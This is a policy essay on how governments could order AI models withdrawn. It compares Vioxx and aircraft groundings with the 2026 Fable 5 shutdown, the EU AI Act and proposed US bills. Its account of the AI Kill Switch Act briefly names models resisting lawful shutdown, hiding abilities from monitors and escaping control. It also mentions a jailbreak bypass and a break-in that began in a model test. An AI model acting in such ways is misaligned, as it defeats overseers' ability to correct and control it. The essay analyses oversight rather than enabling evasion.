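Drug regulators have long dealt with side effects that look like ordinary illness. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Many people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so no single heart attack could show that the drug was dangerous.

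The first clear warning came in 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether Merck was right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the risk added to the drug's label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

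Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It had randomly assigned 2,586 patients to take the drug or a placebo. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. After adjusting for the Vioxx group's slightly shorter follow-up, the difference is about 2.7 standard deviations. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

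Such a small trial was enough because Vioxx nearly doubled the risk. It would have missed a 5% rise completely.

Researchers used population data to estimate how many people Vioxx had harmed. Because Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer, has its own hospitals, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues could link prescriptions to later heart disease in the records of 1.4 million patients. In 2005 they estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Peter Jüni and colleagues, who pooled the earlier trials in 2004, concluded that the danger had been evident by the end of 2000, almost four years before the drug was withdrawn.

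Even then, the evidence left experts divided over what to do. The FDA never ordered the withdrawal. In February 2005 its advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck did not bring it back.

### Whether statistics could support withdrawing a model

Evidence like this could support withdrawing an AI model, and part of it would be easier to collect than it was for Vioxx. Developers already give new versions to some users before others. If they chose those users at random, both groups would be equally affected by age, loneliness and the time of year. The comparison would also be with the older model, which many users would go back to after a withdrawal, whereas a placebo trial does not show whether patients would be better off on another drug.

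The weak point is the data on outcomes, because OpenAI has conversations rather than the hospital records that Graham and colleagues had. Linking chatbot accounts to medical records would require users' consent and strong privacy protection, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. Researchers could instead survey a random sample of users in each group about sleep, mood and relationships. A survey would detect common problems fairly well, but it would reveal hardly anything about a psychiatric emergency that affects one user in 10,000.

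Vioxx stayed the same molecule for its five years on the market, so evidence from 2000 still applied in 2004. But a result about an AI model may describe a version that its developer has already replaced. The result would still be useful if the new version was trained with the same methods, much as the FAA extended its concern about the MD-11's engine pylons to the DC-10.

If a randomized comparison found that a new version doubled the rate of a serious harm, there would be a good case for returning to the old version, even if nobody could identify the users the new one had hurt. A 5% rise in that harm in national statistics after a release would not be enough, since too many other things could explain it, but it would be a good reason to run the comparison. If the evidence fell between these two cases, officials would have to weigh the harm against the benefits to everyone else, as the FDA's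 divided advisers did.

A study of diffuse harm needs months of data, whereas a regulator could ground the 787 on the day of its second battery failure. Such a study is therefore better suited to deciding whether a model should stay in use than whether to switch it off immediately. The delay also depends on who sees the results. Merck had to report its trials to the FDA, which could question the company's explanation, while AI developers constantly compare versions of their models and publish little of what they find.

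## Who may order a withdrawal, and by what procedure

The FDA could question Merck's account of Vioxx because Merck had needed the agency's approval to sell the drug. Aviation regulators have the same kind of authority over aircraft manufacturers for as long as the aircraft flies. No US agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so when officials wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026, they used an export law.

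### What a certificate gives the regulator

FAA engineers can compare a failed part with the approved type design, even years later. If the FAA decides that only a design change will correct an unsafe condition, it can still require the manufacturer to submit one for approval.

The FAA can also suspend the type certificate itself. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate on June 6, and US airlines could not fly the aircraft again until July 13.

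A manufacturer can appeal a suspension to the NTSB, which is separate from the FAA. If the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension applies at once. The manufacturer then has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide.

In 2019 the FAA used its general power to issue emergency orders to ground the 737 MAX, without suspending the aircraft's certificate. Certification contributed more to the FAA's knowledge of the aircraft than to its power to ground it. The agency had understood the MCAS flight-control software poorly, but it had the approved design on file and detailed rules that Boeing's new software had to meet.

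### Country of design and country of registry

The Chicago Convention (the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation) and its annexes divide responsibility for an aircraft between countries. The country that certified the design must send its mandatory safety information to the countries where the aircraft is registered. Each of those countries then adopts the information directly or assesses it and decides what to do. They must also report any mandatory measures of their own to the country of design, so that it learns of problems found elsewhere.

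The FAA therefore cannot ground a Boeing on Brazil's register. It can try to keep the aircraft out of American airspace, but the treaty limits that too. In 1979 several European countries checked their DC-10s and let them fly again while the American suspension was still in force. The FAA kept barring those aircraft from the United States, and British Caledonian and other foreign airlines sued. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled against the FAA, because the treaty requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates unless the other country's standards fall below the international minimum. When the FAA barred foreign 737 MAXs in 2019, most other countries had already grounded the aircraft, so there was little to dispute.

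The home country has much more power over a hosted AI model than over an aircraft, and other countries have much less. Users in Britain and Canada lost access to Fable 5 because of Lutnick's letter to one American company, and their governments had no say. A British regulator that disagreed with the FAA about the DC-10 could let British airlines fly it, but it could not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic and its cloud partners held the weights.

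### A model with no certificate to suspend

Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing and, as Rasser notes, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval before release. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The evaluations give the government some of the knowledge that the FAA gets from certification, but they don't provide an approved description of the model or a published standard that the model must keep meeting.

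The lack of a standard caused the most trouble in June, because officials could not identify a rule that Fable 5 had broken and Anthropic could not show that it had met one. The executive order provides for a threshold above which a model counts as especially capable, but the National Security Agency sets it through classified tests. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) accepts that some technical details must stay secret but argues that the criteria for restricting a company should be public, because nobody can plan around secret criteria.

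CAISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. If developers learn that what they share with it can lead to a shutdown, they may share less. The Atlantic Council article therefore recommends that the conditions for a review not depend on voluntary disclosures. Aviation avoids much of this problem by requiring manufacturers to report failures.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

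The June order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm warned that customers might have compliance duties of their own. A company whose internal software automatically sent requests to Fable 5 could have been unintentionally giving its foreign employees access.

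It is unsettled whether the law covers this. When a customer in Toronto asks a hosted model a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything by doing so. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States covers the release of technology and source code, and someone who chats with a model sees neither its weights nor its code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

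The government has arguments too. BIS has controlled exports of encryption software for decades. A model's answer could contain controlled technology, and sending it abroad might then require a license. Export rules also restrict some services. Americans need permission, for example, to support certain foreign military-intelligence agencies, even if no goods change hands. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, describes the regulations as a plausible basis for the order.

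These arguments would best support a narrow order, such as one forbidding Anthropic to serve a named Chinese military institute, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. The Atlantic Council article makes a similar objection, that export controls work by targeting defined uses such as weapons development, whereas BIS cut off an entire class of users.

Export controls are also unusually hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. A challenger has to argue instead that the agency had no authority at all or violated the Constitution.

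### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued on June 23, made the first kind of argument. In its complaint, quoted by Rasser, the company argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

One possible source was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency. Legion pointed to the law's Berman Amendment, which exempts the exchange of informational materials such as books and films. If a model's answers count as informational materials, the president cannot use the law to block them. Whether they count is a new question, because an answer can be an essay or a working program for breaking into a computer.

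Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The doctrine had featured in the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument. If courts accept it, reinterpreting an old law will not be enough, and Congress will have to pass a new one.

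The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on any of these points. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged action has ended. Legion could argue that its case should continue because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The legality of the June order remains unsettled, and BIS could send another letter on the same basis.

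### What European regulators can do

Unlike the United States government, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power, under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties under the Act began. Developers have until August 2027 to meet those duties for models that were on the market before August 2025.

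The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert it to dangers. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Before requiring a measure, the Commission may negotiate with the developer and make its promises binding. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can appeal to the EU's courts.

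The Act is oddly vague about its harshest measure. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk before it can make a developer reduce that risk, but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets no expiry date. EU law does require measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall. The Commission does not appear to have used the power against any model, but it has had the power for only four months.

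But a European regulator has already forced a withdrawal under a different law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Less than two weeks later, the authority published a list of conditions, including a notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data and a way for people to object. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. The dispute was about privacy, not dangerous abilities, but the procedure was closer to a grounding than the American one of June 2026 because the conditions were public. People outside Italy could still use the same model throughout.

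### Four proposed procedures

Two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, both dated July 23, 2026, would give American officials explicit power to order a withdrawal. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a longer bill on the oversight of frontier models. Rasser's and Maldonado's proposals are less detailed because they were made in articles.

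| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal | How the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A determination that a "covered incident" has happened | None | Petition to the same department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Not specified |
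| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal court after the final order | The developer meets the stated conditions, the risk passes or the order expires |
| Rasser | A new, independent review agency | A 72-hour review, then independent validation and written findings within 30 days | Lapses if officials miss a deadline | Federal courts | Required fixes or a missed deadline |
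| Maldonado | Regulators, with no agency named | A jailbreak shown to the developer, then a failed repair | A fixed period for repair, length not given | An appeals process, not described | The developer verifies the fix |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the department's cybersecurity agency. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident: interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended model behavior that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring; and a loss of control.

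None of these fits what Amazon reported in June. A person who jailbreaks a model is misusing it, and the bill mainly covers models that misbehave on their own. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is how Amazon found the bypass. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

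The Secretary can give an order only after an incident has happened. Under the same rule, an airline regulator could not have grounded the MD-11 for cracks that mechanics found before a crash. But hiding from a monitor counts as an incident, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for somebody to get hurt.

The bill is stronger on checking compliance. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. This would address the worry that a withdrawn model might still be running undetected. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

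The appeal has the same deadlines as one against an emergency suspension of an aircraft certificate, with 48 hours to petition and five days for an answer. But the manufacturer petitions the NTSB, while the AI company would petition the department that gave the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish the reasons for the order or state the conditions for lifting it.

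#### The FRONTIER Act

This bill covers dangers that nobody has exploited yet. The Secretary of Commerce could act on a present or impending risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. An order could cover only some of a model's uses or users, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. It could also stop a developer from using a model internally, which the Medicare breach showed can matter.

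The Secretary could issue a provisional order and make the full finding later. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Every order would have to state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the risk, whereas Lutnick's letter of June 12 contained no technical conditions. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift an order.

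The sponsors also anticipated some of the problems with finding every copy. An order would automatically cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, and models later trained largely on the original's answers. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade it, which would presumably include a cloud company that kept serving the model.

Anthropic's main defense in June was that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities. That defense would carry less weight under the bill, which disregards information people can easily get elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind. Maldonado would give the defense much more weight.

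Court review is the bill's weak point. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer but would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Even a developer that applied on the first day could wait 30 days for the Secretary's decision and another week for a final order. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under this bill Lutnick could have kept the June suspension in place for its full length without a court reviewing whether the evidence was adequate. He would have had to give Congress his reasons within three days, but the bill requires publication only of final orders.

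A Secretary could also avoid some of the bill's evidence requirements. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any assessment methods the department has published, but the department could simply publish none. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing.

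#### Rasser's 72 hours and Maldonado's repair period

Rasser argues that three days would be enough, even for a model that its developer tested for months, because his agency would only check a specific claim, such as whether a reported jailbreak works. It would check the claim against results from a 30-day review before each release. The emergency procedure therefore depends on something like certification, much as the FAA could act on the 737 MAX within days because it had years of design data. Without the earlier review, the agency would spend its 72 hours learning how the model works.

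Maldonado would give developers written notice and a chance to respond, as well as a period for repairs. She notes that the government presented its evidence orally in June, which may be one reason the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. The administration could adopt these steps without waiting for Congress. Her procedure is the fairest to a developer acting in good faith, but it needs an exception for urgent dangers, and she does not say who would decide when that exception applies.

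The Atlantic Council article falls between these proposals. CAISI would make the finding, BIS would enforce it, Congress would see it within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Separating the finding from its enforcement is a good idea because the people who test the model would not be the ones who want it offline. But the article would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which would rule out acting on a dangerous ability before anyone used it, when a withdrawal does the most good.

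#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was trying to get it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it fails. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

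The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are still changing it. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would instead let states keep more protective laws, Broadband Breakfast reports, but no bill text has followed.

Both bills also depend on expertise that the government mostly lacks. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule.

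### The fear of political abuse

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. Anthropic has reason to fear this. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk three months before the June order, and the Pentagon's research chief had called Amodei "a liar" on social media. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to penalize AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression.

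Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a federal AI agency cannot work. In June the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of almost all federal agencies, with the Federal Reserve as the exception, so any AI regulator would answer to the White House. Gadinis prefers the accounting model, in which an independent board writes the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require accounting standards that began with a private body in London.

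Supporters of a statute reply that the government already has the power and uses it without rules. Lieu argues that the June order shows this, because officials had to improvise with a trade law. Rasser adds that the order began with one company's private report about another's product. In his view, outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

The reply is mostly right about June. Lutnick needed no published evidence, no outside review and no end date, which would suit a president who wanted to hurt an AI company. But the reply holds only if a new law replaces the improvised power. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls as they are, so an official could choose whichever route had fewer safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would forbid any other federal action against a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer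 could sue to stop one. However, a future Secretary could repeat Lutnick's stated reason in June, that foreign military intelligence might get the models, and argue that the bill did not apply.

The Slaughter decision weakens some of Rasser's safeguards. He wants fixed terms for the agency's leaders, but these offer little protection if the president can fire them at any time. That doesn't mean Gadinis is right to give up on an agency. The FAA is part of the Transportation Department, and the law has never protected its head from being fired. Trump himself announced the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019, but few people suspected a political motive, because two aircraft had crashed, dozens of other countries had reached the same conclusion and the fixes required of Boeing were set out in writing.

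Independent auditors could supply some of that outside evidence for AI. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But an auditor cannot order a company to switch off a model, so somebody in government would still need that power. Under the bill, the Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the auditors.

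Officials can also leave a dangerous model running for political reasons. None of these proposals would force them to act against a developer they favor, though all limit what they may do to one they dislike. The Secretary of Commerce could receive an auditor's warning under the FRONTIER Act and do nothing. Publishing such warnings after a delay would at least let Congress and the public ask why the Secretary hadn't acted.

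### What a national order can do about foreign models

An American order would work best on a foreign model that reaches its users through American companies. Officials could tell cloud providers to stop hosting it and app stores to stop offering it. The Commerce Department did something like this in 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, a few months later, from updating it. People who already had the software could legally keep using it.

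Italy's data protection authority faced the same limit. In January 2025 it ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights and run the model without sending data to DeepSeek.

The FRONTIER Act could in principle apply to a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but a fine of $10 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets. The order would bind people who act together with the developer. A company like Airbnb that downloaded a model long ago and runs its own copy is probably not acting together with the developer, so officials would need a separate law to reach it.

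Countries could also agree to act together, as they do with aircraft. Rasser suggests starting with the ten governments whose AI testing bodies already cooperate in an international network. They would first accept each other's security evaluations, then develop common tests, and only much later coordinate export controls. For open-weight models, China's cooperation would matter most. Rivals already share safety rules in aviation. China belongs to the Chicago Convention and was among the first countries to ground the 737 MAX, but that was an American aircraft that its own citizens were flying on. Persuading China to restrict a Chinese model because Americans consider it dangerous would be much harder.
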